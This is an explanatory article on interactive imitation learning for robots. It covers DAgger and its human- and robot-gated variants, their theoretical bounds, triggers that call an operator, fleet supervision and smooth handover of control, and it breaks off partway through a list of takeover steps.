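# Interactive imitation learning with human intervention: forgetting, instability and safe shared control

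## How a robot learns from being corrected while it works

In interactive imitation learning, a person gives a robot feedback while it works, and the robot's control program improves from that feedback. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, distinguish this from the older practice of recording every example before learning starts. The feedback may be a grade, a ranking or a spoken hint. Often the person gives it physically, by taking over the controls.

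A robot arm might push connectors into sockets successfully until one catches on the rim and tilts, and the arm keeps pushing. A woman watching nearby takes over with a hand controller, backs the arm off, straightens the connector, pushes it in and returns control to the arm, which moves on to the next connector. A computer records the camera images and her actions during the correction. That evening, engineers retrain the control program on this recording and all the earlier data. The arm may then be able to handle the next tilted connector by itself.

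The control program is the *policy*, which is learned and maps what the robot senses to the action it takes. The woman is the *operator*, the person who supervises the robot and can take control of it. Anyone else within the arm's reach is a *bystander*. Her takeover is an *intervention*, a period when the operator takes control from the policy. *Shared control* is the wider term for any arrangement in which human and policy both determine the robot's motion, either in turns, as here, or at once, as when an operator nudges an arm that the policy is still driving.

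Before the corrections began, the arm needed a policy good enough to be worth watching. Such a policy usually comes from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person operating the robot through the whole task. The standard way to use them is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the demonstrated actions. For each moment of the recording, the network receives the sensor readings and produces an action, and training adjusts the network until its action matches the operator's.

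Many current policies predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, instead of a single action. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that this leaves open when the robot should use new observations to replace a sequence it has already begun. Many current policies are also *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large pretrained policies that take images and a verbal instruction and output robot actions.

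Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, note that demonstrations suit complex tasks but cover a limited range of situations and can be burdensome to give. A correction targets a specific weakness in the robot's behaviour, but it depends on the teacher noticing the error and may not convey all of the desired behaviour.

### Why small errors grow

The limited range of demonstrations matters because a policy's actions determine what it sees next. A skilled operator rarely tilts a connector, so the demonstrations contain few tilted connectors. If the policy makes a slightly wrong movement and tilts the connector, it sees an image unlike any in its training data, and its next action is likely to be worse. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy brings about is called *covariate shift*.

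*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The policy cloned from it sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because the training data had no example of getting unstuck. More recordings of the same expert did not help, because Mario never got stuck in those either.

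The same work states how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), so that no run can cost more than T. Let ε be the chance, at an average step, that the policy picks a different action from the expert's. For behaviour cloning, with ε measured on the situations in the demonstrations, the guarantee is

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

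Over T steps, the policy makes Tε mistakes on average. Each mistake can leave it unable to recover for the rest of the task, adding a loss of up to T. Multiplying the two gives T²ε. On some tasks the extra loss does grow this way, so a more careful proof could not remove the square.

Now measure ε on the situations the policy itself brings about. The guarantee becomes

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε,

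where u is the cost of recovering from one error: the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert acts from then on. When an expert can put things right in a few steps, u is a small number and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. When the error is a dropped glass, u may be as large as T, and the two bounds coincide.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the behaviour-cloning bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, the highest cost a run can have. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that a policy that copies the operator correctly 99 times in 100 fails at every step. The interactive bound is u × 100 × 0.01 = u. If an expert can repair any slip for a cost of five, the policy's cost is at most five more than the expert's.

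The actual cost can be well below the bound, though. If slips are independent and can never be undone, the policy goes off course at some point in 63% of runs, and the average across all runs is about 37 of the 100 steps spent off course. That is poor performance, but the cost is still well below 100. An ε of 0.01 is also harder to reach on the policy's own situations than on the demonstrations, because the policy must then match the expert in the messy situations too.

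### DAgger

The interactive bound applies to any policy that rarely errs in the situations it creates, but nobody can list those situations before the policy runs. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed running the policy, seeing where it ends up, and asking the expert what to do there. They called this procedure DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recording by behaviour cloning.
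2. That policy runs. Optionally the expert shares the driving: at each step a weighted coin toss executes the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise.
3. For every situation visited, whoever was driving, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken.
4. These labelled situations join all the earlier data, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
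5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

Keeping the old data matters because each new policy then has to do well in every situation that earlier policies ran into, and the collection gradually fills with situations a learned policy is likely to meet. The weight β normally starts at 1, since there is no learned policy yet, and then falls. Dropping it straight to 0 often worked best.

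One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game in which a human was the expert and the kart could fall off a track floating in space. Each round added one lap, about 1,000 data points. Behaviour cloning did not improve however many laps the human drove, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. The policy from SMILe, an earlier iterative method, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, where stages were roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's policy travelled 3,030 units on average with its best setting, and it also learned to get unstuck.

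The formal guarantee is weaker than these results may suggest. It is that one of the policies in the sequence satisfies the interactive bound, up to a constant, after a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT. For a task of 100 steps, that could mean hundreds of rounds, whereas 15 were enough for the kart. The proof also requires a strongly convex training loss, which is possible with the simple linear controllers in these experiments but not with deep networks in general. Here ε is the error of the best single policy, measured afterwards on all the data. If no policy the network can express fits the expert well, ε stays large regardless of the number of rounds.

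### HG-DAgger, and why labelling is hard for people

A planning algorithm can easily output the action it would take in any situation. People are worse at this, and *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why, using driving as its example.

Drivers steer by turning the wheel, seeing how the car responds, and adjusting. When β is 0, the car never carries out the driver's actions, so the driver has to guess how far to turn the wheel. When β is between 0 and 1, control switches randomly between the driver and the policy many times a second, and the wheel seems to respond late. People are sensitive to small delays and change their behaviour to compensate. They may also overcorrect when they sense that they have only partial control, as pilots do when a series of corrections makes an aircraft oscillate. The policy then learns from actions that differ from those the same person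 would take with full control of the car. Raising β gives the person more control, but at β = 1 the procedure is behaviour cloning again, with its compounding errors. It is also dangerous to let a half-trained policy drive while the only person who could stop it is busy labelling.

HG-DAgger is *human-gated*, meaning the operator decides when an intervention starts (in a *robot-gated* method, the robot decides). The policy drives until the operator judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The operator then takes full control, steers back to safety and hands control back. HG-DAgger adds only the actions from these recoveries to a training set that began with ordinary demonstrations. It then trains the next policy on the whole set and repeats the process.

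Kelly and colleagues tested the methods on a car weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. All methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, and then went through five rounds of training that each added about 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further behaviour cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels got worse as β, the probability that the human's action takes effect at a given step, fell. Their settings would have reduced β to about 44% by the last round, which fits that explanation, but they did not test it separately.

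Kelly and colleagues then tested the policies in a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. Over the first 5,000 samples, the behaviour-cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the HG-DAgger policy had none. These numbers are small and come from five obstacle layouts, and the team treats them more as a reason for further testing than as a result.

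Human gating has drawbacks. HG-DAgger's inventors state that it is unsuitable wherever the operator cannot quickly recognise danger and react. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026), which deals with a task much like inserting the connector into the socket, adds that it requires one attentive person per robot and that takeovers often bring abrupt jumps in the robot's state. DAgger's theoretical guarantee also depends on an expert label for every situation the policy visits. HG-DAgger has labels only for the stretches in which the operator was driving, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over, and its inventors prove no replacement. Most of the robot systems in this line of work nevertheless use human gating, for practical reasons.

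### How much the bounds depend on their assumptions

For over a decade, the standard argument for interactive methods was the contrast between T² and uT. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of this contrast comes from how the error is counted.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, as before, every run could contain exactly one slip, or 99 runs in 100 could be flawless and one wrong from beginning to end. In the first case every run may be ruined and the average extra cost can reach 100, while in the second it is at most 1. The per-step rate ε is the same in both cases, so a proof that starts from ε has to assume the worse one.

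Foster and colleagues instead count the share of whole runs that contain any disagreement with the expert. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, a run driven by the policy and a run driven by the expert are identical up to the first disagreement, so the share is the same whichever of them is driving. The extra factor of T in the old proof came from moving from the expert's situations to the policy's own, and that step no longer adds it.

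What remains is to make the share small. They show that behaviour cloning does so if it minimises the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises the policy according to how little probability it gave to the action the expert took. With n demonstrations, and with N the number of candidate policies the learner chooses among, the shortfall against the expert is then at most of the order of

R × log(N) / n,

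where R is the largest total reward a run can yield. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T, and the shortfall grows with T and not with its square. Under the same conditions, they prove, no interactive method can do better across the board, even when every error is cheap to repair.

This result depends heavily on three conditions. First, the expert must be deterministic. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², even for interactive learning. Second, the learner must use the same network at every step, which is nearly always true in practice. Third, the learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, behaviour cloning did about equally well for runs of 50 and 500 steps, but the learner had the same architecture as the expert,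 which guaranteed the third condition. On a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences call for a more complex expert, performance fell as the sequences got longer.

A human operator does not fit these conditions well. Kelly and colleagues reflect this in their notation, where the driver perceives the full situation and the policy receives only what its sensors deliver. For example, a policy with only cameras cannot reproduce an operator's response to the sound of a connector scraping. Celemin and colleagues stress that people are also inconsistent and make mistakes.

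Theory suggests that interaction helps in just these circumstances. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, a follow-up co-written by Foster, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied learners too simple to represent the expert's policy. They prove that such a learner can match the expert's results if it can represent the *value* of actions, meaning how much reward each will lead to, and can query the expert during its own runs. In general, it cannot do this from recordings alone. In their simulations, the advantage was greatest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The gain required both interaction and the ability to represent value, and plain DAgger did worse than their method.

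Two further results support this, though they mainly concern language models. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) finds that interaction can help when the learner is unable to represent the expert, a benefit separate from limiting the build-up of errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers an expert whose feedback is noisy. Once the noise level exceeds roughly one over the number of steps, learning from recordings alone can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For a task of 100 steps, that threshold is around 1%, and few operators would stay below it.

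So there is still a case for correcting robots as they work, but it now rests less on the length of the task than on the mismatch between what a person does and what a policy can copy. None of these theorems gives a figure for a particular arm and operator. In continuous motion, errors can also grow exponentially, a worse problem that belongs with the causes of erratic behaviour.

### The deployment loop

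In practice, engineers repeat a cycle in which they deploy a policy, intervene when needed, record the interventions, update the policy and redeploy it. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a VLA for folding clothes, follows this cycle closely. Small errors in grasping or aligning the cloth add up over a long fold until the robot reaches states the demonstrations don't cover. The team therefore starts with a policy trained by behaviour cloning and lets it fold while an operator watches. When the policy enters an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state, the operator takes full control and brings the robot back to a point from which folding can continue. The system records only these corrections and adds them to the training set, and training resumes on the enlarged set. As the policy improves, the operator intervenes less often, and the team uses that frequency to judge whether another round is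 worthwhile.

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) reports on a robot that folds a cardboard box and closes the lid. The robot reached only 24% after training on demonstrations, so the team began rounds of correction, each yielding 1 to 1.5 hours of data. Interventions made up around 30% of the data in the first round.

Unlike HG-DAgger, they kept the recording of the whole run, including the parts the policy drove itself, and each update continued from the previous round's model. Training on a mixture worked better than training on whole runs or on interventions alone. This was partly because they had recorded the demonstrations inside a cage and the interventions without one, and a policy trained only on interventions could pick up on that irrelevant difference and perform worse. *DexHiL* (2026), a paper on robot hands, also continues from the previous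 model and gives the scarce interventions extra weight.

Gao and colleagues insist that newly trained weights be validated before release. This is necessary because the new policy will lead the robot into new situations (covariate shift), and the old recordings cannot show how it will act in them.

Each round of correction and training poses three problems. Training on new corrections can erase skills the policy already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The robot can behave erratically during or after learning, even if every correction was sound. The robot also moves under a partly trained policy while it learns, so it can injure the operator or a bystander before anyone has time to take over.

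## Deciding when the human takes over

Whether the human takes over in time depends first on who monitors the robot for problems. In human gating, as in HG-DAgger, the operator does. In robot gating, a program computes a score at each step and calls the operator when the score crosses a threshold.

Human gating lets the operator use everything she knows. She can see that a cable is about to snag on a clamp even if no recording contains such an accident. But she must watch constantly and react quickly, and she still misses problems she cannot see, such as force building up inside a socket, and anything that happens while she glances away. Robot gating leaves her free until the robot calls her, but it misses every failure that does not raise the score, and it interrupts her whenever the score rises for a harmless reason.

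An automatic trigger does not necessarily make the robot perform better. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) compared two arrangements for a navigation task. In one, only the person could switch the robot's level of autonomy; in the other, an automatic controller could switch it too. Navigation performance and the number of collisions were equal. With practice, completion times fell over five trials under both arrangements, though an expert operator still beat the participants at the end. The main reason to use robot gating is therefore to save the operator's attention, which is scarcest when she has other work or other robots to look after.

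### Disagreement and variance

The most direct sign that a policy needs help is that an expert would be doing something else. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a method called SafeDAgger on this idea. It treats a situation as unsafe when

‖policy's action − expert's action‖² > τ,

where τ is a fixed threshold. Evaluating this directly would mean asking the expert at every step, which the method is meant to avoid. Zhang and Cho therefore train a second network, on situations where they know the expert's action, to predict from the camera image whether the gap will exceed τ. When the prediction is yes, the expert drives, and only those situations join the training set. Both networks then retrain.

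In a racing simulator with a rule-based program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed fewer queries than DAgger, and its cars drove more laps without a crash. However, it measured the gap between the policy and the expert only by steering angle, so a policy that steered correctly but failed to brake would have counted as safe.

A single τ also suits some places better than others. Beside a wall, a few degrees of steering can cause a crash, while in open space the same difference is harmless. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, respond by adding a second condition. They train an ensemble, meaning several networks for the same task, and let the policy act only if

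‖average action − expert's action‖² ≤ τ and variance of the networks' actions ≤ χ.

Suppose five networks propose moving a connector sideways by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 mm. The variance is 0.004 mm², and the policy may proceed. If they propose 3, −2, 0, 4 and −1 mm, the variance is 5.4 mm², a sign that the training data did not determine the right action here. Experts usually keep well clear of danger, so Menda and colleagues reason that unfamiliar situations are more likely to be dangerous. In their simulations, the variance condition alone worked better than the disagreement condition alone.

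That reasoning fails in dangerous situations that are familiar, such as a narrow doorway that the robot passes through every day. The method also assumes that the expert mostly acts in one way. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action may lead straight into it. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out, the first condition also requires the expert to supply an action at every time step. With a human expert, this brings back much of the labelling burden that HG-DAgger was designed to remove.

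### Separate thresholds, risk and a budget

If the same threshold is used for handing control to the human and for returning it to the robot, control can switch back and forth several times a second when the score hovers around that threshold. LazyDAgger, an extension of SafeDAgger, avoids this by using two thresholds. The robot calls the operator when the predicted disagreement rises above the higher one, and takes control back only when the disagreement falls below the lower one. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a simpler approach and keeps the expert in control for a short minimum time after every takeover.

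Switching matters because each change of control costs the operator time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, write her burden in one run as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of interventions, L is the time lost in switching to her and back, and I is the average length of an intervention, with L and I both measured in control steps. If she has to walk over from another bench, L dominates, and a few long interventions are cheaper than many short ones.

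Their method, ThriftyDAgger, calls the operator for either of two reasons. The first is *novelty*, measured as in EnsembleDAgger by the variance across several networks. The second is *risk*, which covers familiar situations that leave little room for error, such as the moment when a ring has to go over a peg. To estimate risk they train a *critic*, a learned estimate of how much future reward an action will bring. Here the only reward is for completing the task, so the critic's output Q approximates the chance of success, discounted for delay, and

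risk = 1 − Q.

The robot requests help if novelty exceeds δ or risk exceeds β. It takes control back when its proposed action is close to the operator's actual action and the risk has fallen below its median over the situations the robot has visited. This median is a stricter limit than β, so interventions tend to be long.

The operator states a budget for calls, for example 1% of steps, and δ and β each become the 99th percentile of their score over the situations visited so far. In the experiment below, novelty triggered a call in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, which together came to nearly twice the budget. Each threshold also selects the worst 1% of situations however good the policy is, so a policy that needed help in 10% of situations would still call in only 1% to 2% of them.

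Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on the ring-and-peg task in simulation, starting from 30 demonstrations. They also asked ten people to supervise three such robots at once.

| Method | Interventions per training run | Operator's actions per training run | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with three robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 | 5.1 |
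| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 | 9.2 |

Removing either the novelty or the risk trigger cut ThriftyDAgger's successes from 73 to 49, so both contribute. Its lead over HG-DAgger is harder to interpret. The *intervention ratio*, the share of control steps in which the operator is in control, was about 42% for ThriftyDAgger and 17% for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's policy therefore had roughly twice as many human actions to learn from, which may explain part of the gain. Applying the burden formula to the table's figures, ThriftyDAgger burdens the operator less than SafeDAgger if each switch counts as more than about 8 steps, but less than LazyDAgger only if each switch counts as more than about 52. On a real surgical robot that threaded a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10, too small a difference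 to show which is better.

### When the policy is confidently wrong

Variance across networks measures how much their outputs differ, so it can miss a mistake they all make. The networks learn from the same demonstrations, so they share gaps. If the cameras cannot show that a connector is jammed, all five networks will output a pushing action, with almost no variance.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows both kinds of error in a driving simulator. When the car in front turned suddenly, the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold, although the expert judged a takeover necessary. Later, the variance triggered a call on a curve that the policy could already handle.

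Their remedy, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), learns from the expert's actions when to call. It trains a network Q(s, a) to score an action a in situation s, with higher scores meaning that the expert would be more likely to step in. For situations in which the expert has acted, training pushes the score towards

- −1 for the expert's own action;
- +1 for the policy's action, if ‖policy's action − expert's action‖² > ε.

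A further training term carries scores back from later situations to earlier ones, so the score can rise before the mistake happens. The robot requests help when Q exceeds the 95th percentile of its scores over the situations the robot has visited. It takes back control when the gap between the two actions is no larger than ε, the average gap on the expert's data. The policy's action in a situation stops receiving the +1 label once it matches the expert's, but if the policy keeps making a familiar mistake, training keeps pushing the score for that action towards +1, however small the policy's variance.

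After 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM's driving policy succeeded alone in 82% of test runs, close to the expert's 84%. ThriftyDAgger reached 58%, EnsembleDAgger 60% and HG-DAgger 61%. HG-DAgger's 2,000 steps included every step that the expert watched, so the expert supplied only about 900 actions, against about 1,900 for AIM. This is a fair way to count the expert's attention, but it leaves HG-DAgger's policy with less data. In a grid-navigation task, AIM reached 63% against 42% for ThriftyDAgger and used about a fifth of the expert data.

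The experts in both tests were trained neural networks that always took over according to the same rule, which is the kind of rule AIM was built to learn. People are less consistent about when they step in, and Cai and colleagues did not test AIM with human experts.

### Comparing a run with earlier successes

Another method that doesn't rely on the policy's own confidence is to check whether the current run resembles successful ones. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) does this with a detector called FLOAT, which compares the policy network's internal representations of the camera images so far with those from each demonstration. It uses optimal transport to find the matching with the smallest total difference, and the run's score is the lowest such total across all the demonstrations. FLOAT classifies a run as failing when its score exceeds a high percentile of the scores of successful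 runs. Because FLOAT compares whole sequences, a brief oddity affects the score less than a sustained departure does.

A call goes into a queue, and the next idle operator takes it. If the scene needs to be reset, for example because a mug has fallen on its side, the arm first moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene.

Yu and colleagues report nearly 95% accuracy across four real tasks. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed runs that the detector flags and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone. In their detailed comparison, FLOAT reached 94.5% for pouring marbles but only 80.2% for hanging a mug, where it missed about one failure in five. Even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, the average would be only 93.7%, so the reported figure of nearly 95% presumably comes from different runs.

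Over three rounds of operation, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 points with Sirius, an earlier method that needs constant human watching. ARMADA had more room to improve because it started from a higher rate, since moving back and restoring the scene adds work. Its success rates rose by 25.9 points on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The trigger accounts for only part of this improvement, since the gains shrank noticeably when the team removed the step of moving back.

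FLOAT reacts only after a run has departed from the demonstrations. It flagged some early failures late, and it raised a false alarm when a grasp took unusually long but eventually succeeded. Late detection may be acceptable when a robot drops a mug, but it gives little protection against a sudden collision.

Policies that predict action chunks need a check on the actions as well as on the images, because after missing an object they can go on producing smooth movements that achieve nothing. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares the current images and the first 40 actions of the proposed chunk with a memory of successful runs. It separately scores how similar the images are and how far the actions lie from those that worked. For two-armed robots, the arm with the worse match determines the action score, so a good match on one arm cannot hide a bad one on the other.

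Tang and Zhi calibrate the switch to the operator and the switch back separately, using six successful demonstrations that the policy has not trained on. While the policy is in control, the system rejects a chunk if its image similarity falls in the lowest 5% of calibration values or its action distance in the highest 5%. It calls the operator after two rejections in a row. It returns control to the policy after two acceptances in a row, with both cut-offs tightened to 30%. Under policy control, the system compares the robot only with the matching stage of earlier runs, because similar images can require different actions at different stages. Under operator control, it searches the whole memory, since the operator may have finished a stage or gone back to an earlier one.

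On seven real tasks with two robot arms, including folding towels and packing boxes, the policy's success rate without human help rose from 30.9% to 80.0% after two rounds of correction with automatic switching. The same training procedure reached 68.6% when the operator chose when to switch, and adding ten full demonstrations per task gave 56.0%. Operators spent an average of 123 extra seconds per task with automatic switching, 180 with manual switching and about 466 on the full demonstrations. Tang and Zhi attribute the advantage over manual switching to operators handing back control late, which fills the recordings with situations the policy already handles. However, manual switching did slightly better on two of the seven tasks, and each method was tested in 25 trials per task.

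In a separate test, Tang and Zhi moved a box by 5 cm just before the robot opened its lid. AutoIntervene detected every resulting failure and raised no false alarms in ten undisturbed runs. LazyDAgger, which they had adapted to this robot, detected 40% of the failures and called for the human needlessly in eight of the ten undisturbed runs. When they switched off the image score, AutoIntervene missed every moved box, because the policy's actions still looked like those of a successful run. The test covers one kind of disturbance, with ten runs per condition.

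### False alarms and fleets

Even a good detector can make many needless calls if few states need help. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 states need help, and that a detector flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It makes 45 correct calls and 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 needless ones, so about half of its calls are needless. If the policy improves until only 10 states in 1,000 need help, the same detector makes 9 correct calls and 49.5 needless ones, so 85% of its calls are needless. The operator then has good reason to respond less quickly, even though the detector's error rates have not changed.

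A lower false-alarm rate greatly reduces the number of needless calls. FLOAT wrongly flagged about 0.7% of individual steps in a marble-pouring task, and at that rate the first detector would make only six or seven. Neighbouring states also tend to trigger a detector together, so an operator is interrupted fewer times than these counts suggest.

Calls for help matter more when one person looks after several robots. If an operator serves ten robots and each independently needs help 5% of the time, the chance that none needs her is 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9%, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 31.5%. Two or more therefore need her at once 8.6% of the time, although on average the robots take up only half of her time. If half the calls are needless and take as long as the real ones, each robot occupies her 10% of the time, and the chance that two or more call at once rises to 26%.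 Doubling the fleet to twenty robots, with no needless calls, also raises it to 26%.

Real fleets are likely to do worse. Robots that run the same policy in the same building may all fail when the lighting changes, and a robot waiting in the queue still needs help when the next one requests it. Waiting may be safe for an arm that can hold still but unsafe for a car in traffic.

In the study with three simulated robots, participants played a memory game with cards between requests for help, except under HG-DAgger, where they only watched the robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they completed 9.2 tasks on average and found 33 pairs of cards. With SafeDAgger, which interrupted them about 22 times, they completed 3.0 tasks and found about 18 pairs. With LazyDAgger, they completed 5.1 tasks, the same as with HG-DAgger, but also had time for the card game. Letting the robot decide when to request help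 was therefore not enough to increase the number of completed tasks; the requests also had to come at useful moments.

In ARMADA's 20-minute sessions on real hardware, three towel-folding robots produced more than twice as much correction data as a single robot. But a person still had to reset the scenes by hand, and this work grows with the number of robots.

### An automated helper before the human

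Operators have less to do if a program can handle routine problems. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) trains a scheduler that repeatedly chooses what controls the arm. It can leave the learning policy in control, steer the arm back to a nearby point on a successful demonstration, or run a coded plan built from preset movements and estimated object positions. The scheduler learns the value of each choice from its results, with a small penalty each time it uses assistance. The operator can override all three at any time.

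Such a scheduler could keep choosing the reliable coded plan and never detect that the policy has improved. The system therefore reserves regular stretches in which the policy must work unassisted. These stretches get longer after several good ones in a row and shorter after a large deviation or a safety stop. Performance during them measures the policy's competence directly, without relying on the policy's own confidence.

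On five real tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 89.7% of trials, against 83.7% for the best alternatives. The human intervention ratio during training was 0.77%, compared with 54% for a method in which the operator makes all the corrections. Most of those corrections were still necessary, but the automated help now made them, and it and the human together were in control for 56% of the steps. On one task, however, the policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91% during training.

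Learned timing explains only part of this result. When Lin and colleagues replaced the scheduler's choices with fixed random proportions, success fell from 88% to 75% on one task and from 85% to 80% on another. Without the coded plan, success fell to zero on both tasks. Much of the human effort has therefore moved from correcting the robot to preparing a program that can already do much of the task.

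### How well systems learn when to ask

The inventors of most of these methods tested them on a handful of tasks. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison of 23 ways to decide when to yield control to an expert and when to request it back. It uses 19 simulated environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 robot tasks. In each, a policy that has mastered the training version faces a changed version, with help available from an expert it has not encountered before. The score is the reward earned minus a penalty for each step the expert takes, calculated for a range of penalties.

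No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with only the frequency tuned, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The team also trained a switching rule directly on the test conditions with the expert present, which no real system could do beforehand, to see how much the methods could improve. This rule did substantially better in 10 environments.

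In 15 environments, directly trained switching rules did better when they received the raw observations than when they received only the policy's internal signals or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a policy trained only to work alone does not acquire easily usable information about its own limits. To choose a switching rule before the real expert is available, they suggest pairing a deliberately weakened version of the policy with the original, which acts as the expert, and testing which rule works best for the pair. Methods selected this way performed best in 14 environments.

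The experts in this benchmark were programs, every call counted the same, and the comparison did not include ThriftyDAgger or AIM. Random asking is still a useful baseline, because a trigger that cannot beat random calls at the same frequency adds nothing. However, the result is weak evidence of safety, because random calls in 5% of steps can earn a good average reward and still miss 95% of the moments when someone is about to be hurt.

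For a single robot early in training, human gating is usually the better choice, because the operator has to be there anyway and there are too few successful runs to calibrate a detector. Even AIM begins with two runs in which the expert decides when to step in. Robot gating becomes worthwhile once the policy mostly works, failures develop slowly and the robot can stop safely while it waits, since one person can then supervise several robots. The operator still needs a way to take over without a request from the robot, because some failures don't change the detector's score.

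## Passing control between human and robot smoothly

When the operator takes over, their hand is usually in a different position from the robot's, the policy has often planned the next few seconds of motion, and the robot may be pressing against something. A clumsy handover can ruin the correction, and the policy may also learn the clumsy motion because the recording becomes training data.

### Switching and blending

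Sharing control in turns is *switching*. A common way to share it at the same time is *blending*, in which the robot executes a weighted average of the operator's and the policy's commands:

u = αu_human + (1 − α)u_robot.

Here u is a command such as a velocity, and α is the human's share of control, between 0 and 1. Switching is the special case in which α is always 0 or 1.

Blending works well for small disagreements. If the policy moves a connector sideways at 10 mm/s and the operator wants 6 mm/s, an even blend gives 8 mm/s, and she can see the effect and adjust. Blending can fail badly when the operator's and the policy's plans are both sensible but different.

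Suppose a mobile robot is driving at 0.5 m/s towards a pillar 2 m ahead, and must be at least 0.5 m to one side when it gets there. The operator steers left at 0.2 m/s and the policy steers right at 0.2 m/s. Either command alone would move the robot 0.8 m sideways in 4 seconds, enough to avoid the pillar. With α = 0.5 the commands cancel out and the robot drives straight into the pillar. With α = 0.7 the sideways speed is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08 m/s, which moves the robot only 0.32 m, so it still collides. Every α between about 0.19 and 0.81 leads to a collision.

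A real operator would notice and steer harder, but she would then be working against the policy. A safety filter could stop the robot in time, but it would not determine which side the robot should pass on.

One remedy is to let the operator's input change the robot's plan as well as its current motion. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that predicts a cone-shaped region the operator is likely to be heading for. The robot plans the next stretch of its path inside that region, then continues the path to the final goal. If the prediction is right and the operator steers left, the robot soon plans to go left too.

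Ten people tried the method on a real robot. They spent 60.4% less time steering than under direct control, and 10.1% less than with a simpler, rule-based form of shared control. By these figures, the simpler method already saved about 56% compared with direct control, so predicting the operator's intention added only a little.

### A takeover, step by step

Most of the correction methods described so far use switching. A smooth switch and return involves five steps.

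1. **Align the input device with the robot.** If the robot copies the absolute position of the operator's hand, and her hand is 12 cm to the left of the matching position, the arm will lurch 12 cm to the left when she takes over. In Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCopilot*, motors keep the operator's device in the same pose as the robot while the policy runs, so the two already match.

2. **Use relative motion.** The robot's target becomes its own pose at takeover plus whatever movement the operator's hand has made since. At the moment of takeover that movement is zero, so the command does not jump even if the alignment is imperfect. Without this step, any remaining misalignment becomes a sudden motion. The drawback is that the operator may run out of room to move her hand, and must then disengage, reposition it and engage again.

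3. **Clear the queued action chunks.** The policy in Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, predicts 32 poses at intervals of 0.1 seconds, or about 3 seconds of motion. If old poses stay in the queue, the arm may keep pushing a jammed connector after the operator has begun to pull it back. When Xu and colleagues tested ordinary takeovers, they emptied the controller's command buffer and set its stiffness to zero, so that the policy no longer affected the arm.

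4. **Hand back without leaving an offset.** If the system keeps adding the operator's last correction to the policy's commands, the arm will drift after she has stopped correcting it. The device must also start following the robot again, or it will be misaligned at the next takeover.

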